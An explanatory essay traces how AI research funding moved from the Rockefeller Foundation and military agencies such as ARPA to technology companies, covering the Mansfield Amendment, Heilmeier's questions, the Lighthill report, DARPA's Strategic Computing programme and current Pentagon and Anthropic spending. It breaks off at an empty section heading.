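# How the shift from military to corporate funding redirected AI research

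## Who has paid for AI research since 1956

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as reasoning, learning and understanding speech. The research has needed funders because it has nearly always needed expensive computers. In the United States, a private foundation and two companies paid for the meeting that launched the field in 1956. The armed services were already paying for some of the research, and from 1962 one Pentagon agency supplied most of the money for about three decades. Today companies pay for most of the leading work.

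Funders influence which laboratories grow, which problems doctoral students can get funding to work on, and sometimes which results outsiders can read. The shift from military to corporate money may therefore have changed the field's content as well as its size. That possibility matters a good deal for *safety research*, the technical and applied work to find or reduce present or future harm from AI systems, because companies that sell these systems now pay for much of that research.

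*Compute* is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. A *model* is a program that has learned its behaviour from data, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time. *Basic research* is done to understand something, while *applied research* is done for a stated use.

Funders budget for basic and applied research separately, but the distinction is often unclear. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes a Pentagon fellowship for "blue sky" work. The call for proposals defines basic research as study without specific applications in mind, but also includes a request for a connection to long-term national security needs. Budgeting decisions can also affect how much research counts as applied. Figures in *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing,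 put federal spending on AI research in 1984 at $57 million, 22 percent of it applied, excluding one new military programme. Managers had budgeted that entire programme as applied research, and including it raises the total to $106 million and the applied share to 58 percent.

### A foundation grant and an Air Force computer

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, wrote two articles in 1950 on how to program a computer to play chess. In 1953 Shannon arranged for two younger mathematicians, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, to work at Bell Labs. In 1955 McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of work on machine intelligence at Dartmouth College.

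The foundation's officers had doubts. One officer, Robert Morison, pressed for a wider circle of participants, and the applicants revised their proposal accordingly. The foundation gave $7,500, roughly $90,000 in today's money, mainly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses. The companies paid their own staff. The National Research Council judged that McCarthy would not have had the foundation's attention without Shannon, so Bell Labs contributed prestige as well as a salary.

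IBM seemed for a while to be the natural home for the new field. It took McCarthy into its laboratories after the workshop, and Rochester, as a visiting professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1958–59, helped him develop LISP, which became an important programming language for AI. The company then lost interest. In about 1960 an internal report argued strongly against broad support for AI, although work on checkers and chess continued.

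Though IBM was a private funder, much of its own revenue came from military work. In the 1950s it earned more from custom military systems than from its standard computers, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*. Rochester had been chief designer of the IBM 701, nicknamed the "Defense Calculator", which IBM sold almost entirely to government agencies and defence contractors.

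The military also paid more directly for research presented at Dartmouth in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to report on their work, which by that summer had produced the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in formal logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. The Air Force paid for nearly all of this work through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had set up after the war, and also paid for the computer on which much of the programming was done.

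Historians therefore disagree about how AI began. The National Research Council places the origin of the concept in the private sector, while the column in Communications of the ACM treats AI as a Cold War project from the beginning. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because private patrons paid for the meeting and much of the thinking that led up to it, while a military patron paid for the field's first substantial program.

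More military support followed, in modest amounts. The Navy funded the university laboratory where Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, early networks of simulated neurons that learned from examples. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for most of Newell and Simon's work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology until the early 1960s. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project in 1957 on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. They received a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and in return supervised some of the laboratory's graduate students. AI was typical in relying on military money, since military agencies supplied about 80 percent of all federal research and development funding in that decade.

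### One dominant patron, then many companies

AI funding grew sharply after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) opened its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). The office funded computing in general, and its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, justified AI as a key to better military command systems. At MIT alone, an IPTO-funded project on shared computing spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant each year. ARPA gave most of its AI money to a few favoured universities, at first on loose terms and later with demands for military usefulness.

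In 1988, the Defense Department still provided 84 percent of federal funding for AI research, or $229 million of $274 million, according to the National Research Council. DARPA alone provided about two thirds of the federal total.

The column in Communications of the ACM attributes this dependence partly to the concentration of early work in a few well-connected laboratories and to the price of computers, but gives most weight to the field's failure, over its first few decades, to produce technology with clear commercial potential. That failure would also help explain why companies came back in the early 1980s, when they could sell expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) and special computers to run them. A large new DARPA programme also drew in venture capital. Cheaper general-purpose workstations then ruined the market for the special machines, buyers began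 to doubt the expert systems, and both funding for AI and confidence in it fell in the late 1980s.

Federal agencies kept paying for AI research through the 1990s while AI methods spread quietly into commercial software. The animated assistant in Office 97, for example, was based on a 1993 Microsoft project that drew on earlier, publicly funded work for pilots and flight engineers. NASA had sponsored that work while some of the Microsoft researchers were still students at Stanford.

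The present period began around 2012, when a University of Toronto neural network running on graphics chips made for video games won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Technology companies had the data and computers to take that method much further. They soon hired many of the people who understood it, and they now build nearly all frontier models.

| Period | Main funder | Typical problems |
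|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s to 1956 | Bell Labs, IBM and the Rockefeller Foundation, with the Air Force already paying for some research | Chess, theory of automata, an agenda for the field |
| 1956–1962 | Air Force and Navy | Theorem proving, general problem solving, perceptrons |
| 1962–1983 | ARPA (later DARPA) | Problem solving, language, vision, robots, speech |
| 1983 to about 1990 | DARPA, with venture capital and corporate buyers | Expert systems, military applications, speech |
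| About 1990 to 2012 | Federal agencies, beside growing company laboratories | Speech recognition, decision aids, learning from data |
| Since 2012 | Technology companies, their investors and their customers | Image recognition, language models, general-purpose assistants |

The dates are approximate and the periods overlap. Each period also had funders besides the main one. For example, NASA helped to start one of the first expert systems because it wanted to analyse chemical samples on other planets.

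This history is mainly American because American money dominated the field for so long. In the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, and American companies have built most of the leading models since. In Britain the main funder was a civilian research council. It commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill's critical report, published in 1973, to justify withdrawing money from the country's most important AI laboratory, at Edinburgh. In China, companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek build the best-known models, within national plans that the state sets and partly finances.

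### What the Pentagon and the companies spend now

The Pentagon has not stopped paying for AI. For 2024 it asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI research, development, testing and evaluation, as Widder and colleagues report. The phrase covers far more than science, since it takes in the building and testing of equipment. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* has a figure of $58.5 billion for AI. (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.)

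It would be easy to read those two numbers as a thirtyfold rise in military AI research, and it would be wrong. The larger one also includes joint command and control, the systems that link commanders, sensors and weapons, as the trade outlet MeriTalk makes clear. The law firm that published Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* breaks out the main parts:

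- $46 billion for computing infrastructure, spread over several years
- $6.8 billion for fitting existing AI, some of it commercial, into military systems and office work
- $2.3 billion for two command-and-control systems
- $2.2 billion for research and development of AI techniques

The last item most closely matches the $1.8 billion of 2024. If the two categories are comparable, which is uncertain, the research request has grown by about a fifth in three years, before adjusting for inflation.

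The $46 billion would buy government-owned computing, regional centres near military commands and containerised computers for use in the field, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The money has only been requested, and all of it depends on a special budget bill outside the yearly appropriations. When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the 2027 proposals, Congress had passed neither the defence authorization nor the defence appropriations act.

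Other large military figures are misleading in a similar way. The 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomy, but *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*, in the trade paper Defense Daily, lists $9.4 billion of that for uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft. The Pentagon's entire basic research budget, which covers every science, is $2.1 billion in the 2027 request, down from $2.4 billion the year before.

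The Pentagon has become a customer for the most capable AI models. It plans to give its whole workforce the latest models from the leading American companies through a platform called GenAI.mil. In the 1960s, the Pentagon's research agency paid laboratories to invent AI and hoped that the armed services would find a use for it. The services now buy finished products that companies designed largely for other people.

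Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has had to publish its accounts to sell shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Per month, that is about eight times the Pentagon's research budget line of $2.2 billion a year.

Only part of Anthropic's compute counts as research, because the same chips can train experimental models or serve paying customers. Still, the Pentagon's budget line would exceed Anthropic's research spending only if research took up less than about an eighth of the company's compute, and that is before counting researchers' salaries. Anthropic is also only one of several such companies.

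Infrastructure spending allows a somewhat fairer comparison, since companies and the Pentagon are buying much the same thing. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $895.4 billion of future spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. That $70 billion is one and a half times the Pentagon's entire multi-year request for AI computing.

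A net loss can be a misleading measure of research effort. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment connected with its financing, not spending on research. The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed its sales, is more informative because investors have to cover it. In 2025 it was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). That is over four times the Pentagon's 2024 request for AI research and development.

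A year later, customers were covering nearly all of Anthropic's operating expenses. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in $17 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating loss of $567 million was smaller than a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. "Company money" can therefore come from investors, who may put up with years of research that sells nothing in the hope of a larger return, or from customers, who pay for a model that is useful to them now. Anthropic moved most of the way from investors' money to customers' money in under two years.

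## From open-ended grants to a test of military usefulness, 1962–1983

In its early years IPTO chose people more than projects. Its directors picked a few laboratories they trusted, asked each for a short statement of its plans, and let the researchers change course. From the late 1960s ARPA's directors and Congress moved towards a *usefulness test*, a requirement that a project show its value to the funder's mission. For ARPA, this meant a military need. The test changed what researchers had to promise much more than it changed the total funding they received.

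### Money on trust

Licklider was a psychologist of hearing who had taught at MIT and came to ARPA from a military contractor. Around 1964 he went to Berkeley to offer support to Edward Feigenbaum, then a young and little-known assistant professor. Feigenbaum (1989), in *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum*, guessed that Newell and Simon, his old teachers, had given Licklider his name. Project MAC, the shared-computing project at MIT that spent about a third of its budget on AI, began with a handshake between Licklider and Robert Fano, who headed it. Feigenbaum's own proposals were only slightly more formal. In them he described what he thought was important and roughly how he would pursue it. If he decided midyear that another problem was more promising, nobody at ARPA objected.

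The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, typically gave $25,000 to $35,000 for a computing project, and $75,000 at most. That might pay for one research scientist, one student and part of a professor's salary, but not for the big experimental programs that AI researchers wanted to build. NSF also relied on outside reviewers, who disagreed widely because the discipline was so young. Feigenbaum, who served on its computing advisory board, saw some reviewers rate a proposal excellent and others rate it terrible, giving it a middling average. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave his group a great deal of money over the years, but each renewal took him about six months of work. ARPA required only that he keep the office's director and programme managers informed.

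An ARPA director could back an idea that would have split a committee, but he could also overlook anyone he had never heard of. Feigenbaum thought ARPA cared only about excellence, but he admitted that outsiders saw an "in" group, mostly people who had studied with Newell, Simon, Minsky or Fano. In his Communications of the ACM column, the historian Thomas Haigh notes that Licklider left ARPA, went back to MIT to run Project MAC with ARPA money, and then returned to ARPA for a second term as IPTO director.

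MIT and the Carnegie Institute of Technology were the first two centres. Stanford became the third after McCarthy moved there in 1963. A larger allocation in 1965 let it buy better computers and start five big team projects. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which did research under contract, set up its AI centre in 1966. The National Research Council describes a two-tier system, with these four at the top and Maryland, Massachusetts, Rutgers and Texas among those below.

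The favoured laboratories produced much that people outside AI wanted. *Time-sharing*, which lets many people at separate terminals use one computer at once, suited researchers who worked by running a program, watching it fail and changing it. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, counts McCarthy among the main inventors of time-sharing and regards the freedom ARPA gave researchers as the indispensable part of its contribution to AI. LISP, which McCarthy had designed before IPTO existed, spread through the same laboratories. To run it well, programmers had to make the computer manage its own memory, and later languages such as Java drew heavily on that work.

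Most of the AI was *symbolic*, meaning that the programs manipulated symbols according to explicit rules of logic. At SRI, work on a mobile robot called Shakey led to STRIPS, a program that planned by searching for a series of actions that would lead from the current situation to a goal. At Stanford, Feigenbaum and his colleagues built DENDRAL, the expert system that NASA had helped to start, which used chemists' rules and laboratory measurements to work out the structure of organic molecules.

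Accounts differ on how far military aims shaped this work. The historian Paul Edwards has argued that concern with command and control shaped even Licklider's vision of interactive computing. Haigh is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. Minsky reportedly claimed that Defense Department money was less intellectually corrupting than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been. Both views can be partly right. Licklider had military reasons for wanting people and computers to work together, and those reasons help to explain why ARPA paid for interactive computing at all, but they did not determine the daily work of a graduate student at MIT.

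### Neural networks without a rich patron

ARPA did much less for neural networks. Rosenblatt's perceptrons depended on funding from the Navy. Feigenbaum remembered the Navy's computer science grants as far-sighted but so small that he never applied for one. The National Research Council's list of work supported by Licklider and his immediate successors ranges from theorem proving to graphics. It includes pattern recognition, which Rosenblatt built perceptrons to do, but not neural networks. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Perceptron's Fall*, Marvin Denicoff, who ran the Navy's information sciences programme, later commented on the gap between the Navy's support for Rosenblatt and ARPA's larger backing of symbolic AI.

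The usual explanation for the decline of neural networks is *Perceptrons* (1969), a book in which Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert analysed networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. They proved that such a network cannot compute certain properties of an image if each of its detectors receives input from only a limited part of the image. One such property is parity, meaning whether the number of active points is odd or even. With two points, this is the "exclusive or" of logic, which is true when exactly one is active. Another is connectedness, meaning whether a figure is in one piece.

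Minsky and Papert's theorems still hold, but their judgement that extending the networks would be "sterile" turned out to be wrong. In the 1980s researchers revived the field with multilayer networks and a practical method of training them.

Many people read the book as the end of the whole approach. In a 1996 article in *Social Studies of Science*, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that this reading was a product of symbolic AI's success. Symbolic researchers had built institutions with a system for allocating resources and an established set of authorities, and the official history of the debate reflected their position. Specialists at the time could have interpreted the same results in several ways. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay republished on the Daily Papert website, Papert complained that the standard history gave him a part in something like a fairy tale.

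Some of Haigh's evidence fits Olazaran's argument. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were AI specialists, and all four preferred the symbolic approach. They had founded the three leading laboratories, which also received the most ARPA funding.

A modest version of the claim against ARPA therefore seems right. ARPA generously funded the rival to neural networks, which helped decide where students went and whose opinion counted when the theorems appeared. There is little sign that it took money away from neural network research, which had relied mainly on Navy grants. The stronger claim, that ARPA's preferences caused the decline, is harder to support because there was also a technical obstacle. In 1969 researchers had no widely known way to train a network with several layers. More money might have produced one sooner, but we cannot tell from a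 single history.

### The Mansfield Amendment

ARPA was reviewing its projects for military value before Congress required it to. Its director told a House committee that in late 1967 and early 1968 he and his deputy had reviewed every project to see whether it would make a real military difference, and had tried to redirect those that would not. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts became head of IPTO and gave AI its own formal programme and budget line. A budget line has to be defended to the Pentagon and Congress each year, and the laboratories soon had to supply more interim reports and more tangible results.

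In November 1969, amid public anger over Vietnam and the military's influence in universities, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, as section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the Pentagon from spending money authorised by that act on research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The restriction covered only one year because the act authorised only one year's money.

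Congress softened the wording eleven months later. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970), enacted on 7 October, required only that research have "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", as judged by the Secretary of Defense. In the next section, Congress said that NSF should provide a larger share of support for basic research.

The National Research Council dates the amendment to 1969, while Haigh writes that Congress prohibited ARPA in 1973 from funding work without a direct relation to military needs. The two statutes support 1969. The strict phrase comes from that year's act, which applied to the whole Defense Department rather than to ARPA in particular. The milder 1970 rule covered money from "this or any other Act", so it did not expire with the annual budget. The 1973 date probably reflects when AI researchers felt the pressure most, soon after ARPA became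 DARPA and Lighthill's report appeared.

The strict version had surprisingly little direct effect. Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, how the Pentagon had applied it. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research*, delivered that June, records that the military services reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Only 220 of those had money from the 1970 budget, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of all basic research funding. Most of that money was already committed or went to the services' own laboratories, and the Pentagon cancelled just $2.2 million of planned spending. GAO warned that one year's figures understate the effect, because most projects had received their money in instalments over several years. Many of those that the Air Force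 disqualified, for example, would probably have received more.

Nobody had defined the test, so officials applied it as they saw fit. The Navy dropped a study of diet and tooth decay because most sailors did not stay in the service long enough to benefit. The Army's field office rejected 28 projects that already had funding, and headquarters restored 14 of them. Officials told GAO that nearly any research could pass if someone described it the right way.

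ARPA reviewed 403 projects of its own and passed every one. GAO's auditors doubted some of those decisions. They thought one project, a $9.6 million effort to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, belonged with NSF.

Feigenbaum's recollections help explain ARPA's perfect score. At first he and his colleagues tried to describe the military relevance of their work themselves, but they knew almost nothing about it and the results were silly. ARPA's staff then wrote their own statements and attached them to the proposals, usually without showing them to the researchers. Stanford students later obtained some of these statements through freedom of information requests and confronted McCarthy with a military purpose for his research that he had never heard of.

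Even so, Feigenbaum called the amendment "the end of Eden" because it began the bureaucracy, though he considered it a minor blow, followed by many others. Military computer science programmes outside ARPA lost more, since the Pentagon transferred several of them to NSF. Within AI, the amendment mainly made it respectable to ask what the research had achieved. Around 1970 or 1971 Stephen Lukasik, by then ARPA's director, asked what AI had done for him lately. The researchers wrote a long answer, and their best example was DENDRAL, a program that could match specialists on a hard scientific problem. Lukasik was satisfied. At a meeting of ARPA's researchers in about 1972, he drew the curve of a normal project, which fell to zero after five years, and then a horizontal line for AI, which he called his long-term investment.

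### Licklider's Easter message

The horizontal line lasted about three years. George Heilmeier, an electronics researcher who had helped invent the liquid crystal display, became DARPA's director around the end of 1974, during Licklider's second term at IPTO. On Easter Sunday 1975, Licklider began a long message to the heads of the laboratories he funded, and he sent it on Wednesday, 2 April. A copy survives in SAILDART (1975), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory.

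Licklider wrote that DARPA's leadership was turning away from basic research and towards immediate military problems. It increasingly wanted a military "buyer" ready to take over each idea as soon as someone formulated it. DARPA had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research in just over ten years. When asked what the country had gained, most Pentagon officials replied that they did not know, or "nothing". IPTO's staff would point to interactive debugging, much of time-sharing and expert-level programs such as DENDRAL. Licklider thought the officials really wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were.

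He then set down what Heilmeier wanted from IPTO and, for comparison, some of his own goals.

| Area | Heilmeier's list | Licklider's list |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Pick out key words in a stream of speech; understand speech, if the military has a clear use for it | Let people talk to computers in natural, continuous speech; compress speech so that it can be sent securely |
| Signals and images | Read Morse code through noise and other signals; help another DARPA office with sonar | Interpret photographs automatically |
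| Software | Solve the Pentagon's "software problem" | Remove the excessive cost, delay and error from writing and maintaining software |
| Command and control | Make a real contribution | Build one secure network from satellites, radio and the ARPANET, with message and database services |
| Maintenance | Not listed | Guide poorly trained mechanics through repairs of complex equipment |
| Other | Nothing further | Handle very large distributed databases; model the climate effects of major human projects |

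The two lists overlap more than the message's tone suggests. Both men wanted better software and better command systems, and Licklider's goals were plainly of military interest too. Heilmeier also cared about vehicle maintenance, which Licklider mentioned elsewhere in the message. The lists differed in how far their problems lay from existing methods. A machine that spots a few chosen words is a well-defined device with an obvious customer in military intelligence, while one that converses naturally requires a theory of language, and in 1975 nobody could say when such a theory would arrive.

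Heilmeier and Licklider had a similar dispute over software. Heilmeier wanted short-term results and pressed IPTO to play down longer-term research on *automatic programming*, in which a computer writes its own programs. Licklider wanted to keep this research in the plan as the main hope for a fundamental solution.

On the Monday after Easter, Licklider and a colleague spent an hour and a half with Heilmeier and came away with firmer instructions. DARPA would stop funding AI in what Licklider called an "open-ended stream-of-research way". It would redirect most of the work to measuring how well AI could already serve real military needs, and it wanted NSF or another agency to take over the basic research, or at least a fairer share of it. In the meantime, some contracts would be extended by only about six months. The overall budget would stay level but now had to pay for applications as well,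 so basic research would shrink. Because inflation was high, a level budget was also a cut in real terms.

A draft plan in the same SAILDART file estimates, with a question mark, that DARPA was paying for 75 percent of all AI research, and calls such dependence unsound. The hoped-for transfer happened to some extent. According to the National Research Council, by 1988 DARPA provided $36 million of the $86 million in federal money for basic AI research, or 42 percent. It still paid for most applied AI.

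Licklider saw no point in fighting from inside the agency, but feared that the programme would suffer if he left abruptly. He proposed a compromise in which IPTO would keep pursuing major advances but spend far more on putting them into use, and would bring in companies and military laboratories to do the engineering. He conceded that the science had probably been "playing so much to itself", and thought that contact with users would improve it.

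### Heilmeier's questions

Heilmeier (2007) said in an interview more than thirty years later that some universities had believed they were entitled to DARPA's money. One visitor told him that his job was to get the money to the researchers and that he should not ask them to account for results. Heilmeier's policy was to fund good ideas wherever they came from, rather than to fund universities. He also read every DARPA order, the document that released money to a project, which some of his predecessors had stopped doing.

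He and his staff settled on a standard set of questions, which they called the Catechism. Applicants had to answer them without jargon:

- What are you trying to do?
- How do people do it today, and what limits them?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
- If it succeeds, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
- How long will it take, and what will it cost?
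- What are the midterm and final exams?

Most of these would be reasonable questions for any funder. They also address a fair complaint about the earlier system, since they could in principle let a good idea from an unknown college compete with one from MIT. They are a problem for basic research because researchers have to answer them before doing the work. The benefits that Licklider could point to in 1975, such as better debugging and time-sharing, were largely by-products of work on other problems. A proposal that promised them by a set date and at a set price would have been partly made up.

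But anyone using that argument to defend past research can select the by-products that turned out well, and a funder who accepts it has no grounds for refusing any project. Heilmeier also had a practical reason for wanting quick results. He said that if DARPA solved a problem the armed services already cared about, they would listen more patiently when it proposed something outlandish, such as an aircraft that radar could hardly see.

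Heilmeier could not remember how many projects survived the questioning and thought it more useful to ask how many changed. Skinner views him more kindly than many AI researchers did, presenting him as an effective mediator between the Pentagon's leaders and scientists who preferred to set their own agenda. Licklider's message supports some of that view. Heilmeier gave IPTO plenty of his time, and in the days before Easter he began to favor speech understanding, after having been unenthusiastic about it. He later joined Texas Instruments, where, according to Feigenbaum, he became the most vigorous supporter of AI in industry.

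### Lighthill's report

British researchers faced a test of usefulness that did not come from the military. Brian Flowers, head of the Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill for an outside opinion to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. Lighthill, who had no background in the field, presented the *Lighthill Report* (1972) as the view of a lay person who had spent two months with the literature. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy observed that Lighthill named many authors but cited none of their papers specifically.

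Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of automation for industry and of computer models that helped psychologists and neurologists study the brain. The third part, which lay between these two, was the attempt to build a general science of machine intelligence, largely through robots, and he thought it had achieved little. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes him as valuing AI as a tool for other work but being dismissive of "pure" research into AI itself.

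The council published the report in 1973 as an independent assessment, but Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, showed that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. Agar also found that the conclusions matched Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. The council wanted to leave the field and chose a reviewer who was likely to agree. The steer's effect is hard to judge because Lighthill may well have reached the same verdict without it, but the report was not a neutral measurement of how well AI was doing.

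The Lighthill report's effect in the United States is uncertain. According to the National Research Council, it led the Defense Department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI programme. The panel, which included leading AI researchers, raised some of the same doubts as Lighthill and informed Heilmeier's thinking before he took over the agency. The sociologist James Fleck linked the two reviews to a shift of DARPA money away from robotics. But Saul Amarel, an AI researcher, said the British report "didn't affect this country". Pressure for military relevance had been growing in Washington since 1967, so DARPA would probably have changed direction without the report.

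### Who felt the "first AI winter"

Membership in SIGART, the AI group of the main American society for computer scientists, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), grew rapidly in the 1970s. Haigh used these figures to test the claim, common in popular histories, that money and confidence declined in a first "AI winter" from 1974 to 1980. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after the supposed worst of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by then one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books through the 1970s.

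These numbers rule out a general loss of interest, but they are weaker evidence about funding. A field's membership can rise while its grants shrink, because joining a special interest group costs little and a curious programmer counts as much as a laboratory director.

The evidence suggests that DARPA tightened the conditions on its AI funding but did not cut the amount drastically. The National Research Council reported that DARPA's payments to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" after the first tightening. In 1975, Heilmeier kept the AI budget level. Feigenbaum described the Heilmeier years as rough but could not recall any cuts to his own budget, except perhaps small ones. He remembered Licklider, during his second term at IPTO, telling him to ask for twice as much.

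Some groups did suffer. SRI had committed heavily to robotics and lost out when DARPA moved money elsewhere. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled in *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) that Heilmeier tried to cut back AI, especially speech recognition. DARPA ended its Speech Understanding Research programme without the planned second phase. Researchers in automatic programming had to defend work that would not produce results soon. In Britain, the council had intended to target Edinburgh from the beginning.

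Most AI researchers had never had an open-ended ARPA contract. Haigh points out that the large, informally agreed grants went to a few institutions, while the field was spreading through many others. The people at those few institutions and their students gave the keynote lectures and wrote the memoirs, so their bad years came to be remembered as a winter for the whole field. At the main international AI conference in 1977, which drew nearly 1,000 people, founders of the field and their academic descendants gave at least six of the nine invited papers.

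Feigenbaum's group fared best because its methods suited the new conditions. An expert system needs a narrow subject and a specialist to supply the rules, so it was fairly easy to apply to a customer's problem. By 1975 IPTO was funding HASP, a project that applied Feigenbaum's approach to sonar, which was on Heilmeier's list. Meanwhile, NIH was giving him and his Stanford colleagues about a million dollars a year for DENDRAL and for a computer that served AI researchers in medicine across the country.

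## How target applications and scored tests steered DARPA's research after 1983

In 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program, with planned funding of $1 billion over ten years. Heilmeier had made researchers explain how their work would be useful, but in the new programme DARPA chose the uses itself. It named three machines it wanted for the armed services and set dates for contractors to demonstrate them. In the same decade, it also began comparing research groups each year on a shared test. These tests outlasted the machines because researchers without DARPA funding adopted them too.

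### Three machines for the armed services

Robert Kahn, who ran IPTO, wanted the programme to pay for better chips, computers and AI software, and to let applications follow. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, doubted that Congress would fund a "technology base" and wanted to tell legislators what commanders in the field would get, and when. Kahn thought technology too unpredictable for such promises, but he gave way. Fear of Japan helped win support for the plan. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Feigenbaum campaigned for public money by presenting Japan's Fifth Generation computing project as a threat to American industry.

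Much of the evidence about the programme comes from Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. According to Roland, the official who withdrew the money feared that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would exploit an unfavourable one. The historians never got full access to DARPA's files, but they found many documents in former employees' garages and attics. An account published by the Good Science Project uses their work to describe the three machines in detail.

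The Army's autonomous land vehicle was the most ambitious application. DARPA wanted a scout that could drive itself more than 30 miles, at a top speed of almost 40 miles an hour, while planning its route, recognising landmarks and avoiding obstacles. The Army saw no pressing need for one and did not help pay for its early development. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped define the applications, asked vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers too cautious and, as he put it, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected and settled for a compromise. Their funding also grew, as DARPA's yearly budget for image understanding rose from $2–3 million to $8–9 million.

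Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract, worth $10.6 million, and the University of Maryland supplied vision software. In the first demonstration, in 1985, the vehicle followed a road for about 1,000 metres at roughly walking pace. It passed a harder test that November. But the software behaved differently from day to day as light and shadows changed, and one obstacle-avoidance program that worked on the demonstration road failed in a parking lot. Preparing for a demonstration could take six months, which left the company little time to try new methods from the universities, although DARPA had intended the vehicle as a test bed for them.

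Late in 1987 Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told a review panel that DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle project was "too much demo-driven" and that the contractor, Martin Marietta, was looking for existing techniques. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the project in April 1988.

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, had anticipated the problem. Around the beginning of 1986, the agency started paying Carnegie Mellon for its own vehicles, called NavLab, at $1.2 million for the first two. The university had no yearly speed target, so its researchers could test slow methods that gave a more accurate picture of the road and wait for faster computers. Haigh considers NavLab an important foundation for later work. DARPA funded Carnegie Mellon and Martin Marietta to pursue the same goal, and Carnegie Mellon, which had looser deadlines, did more of the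 new research. The comparison is imperfect because Carnegie Mellon also knew far more about computer vision.

For the Air Force, contractors had to build a pilot's associate, a kind of electronic crew member. Five expert systems would handle mission planning, the condition of the aircraft, the surrounding situation, tactics and communication with the pilot. Lockheed and McDonnell won contracts of $13.2 million and $8.8 million. Both companies offered to cover half the development costs because they expected the work to help them bid for the next fighter.

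In a March 1988 simulation, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing. The five expert systems also gave conflicting advice at times, because each had its own objective. Lockheed's engineers responded with a method for inferring what the pilot was trying to do. By about 1991 it was clear that the associate would not reach a working cockpit. It could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the resulting positions. Two Air Force officers on the project listed what researchers still had to supply, including better ways to reason under uncertainty and to check that such a system was correct.

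The naval battle manager did best. Its developers installed a test version near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Officers used each version and reported what was wrong with it. By 1987 the system had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes. Carnegie Mellon helped build a related system for individual ships, although most of its researchers had no security clearance. They worked with invented data and gave the Navy a new version twice a year.

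These outcomes fit how far each goal was beyond existing methods. Planning from data that the Navy already collected suited expert systems, while driving across open country required computer vision that nobody had. Having a customer who wanted the product also helped. The choice of target therefore largely determined whether researchers did new science, refined a tool or rehearsed a demonstration.

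### Where the money went, 1984–1988

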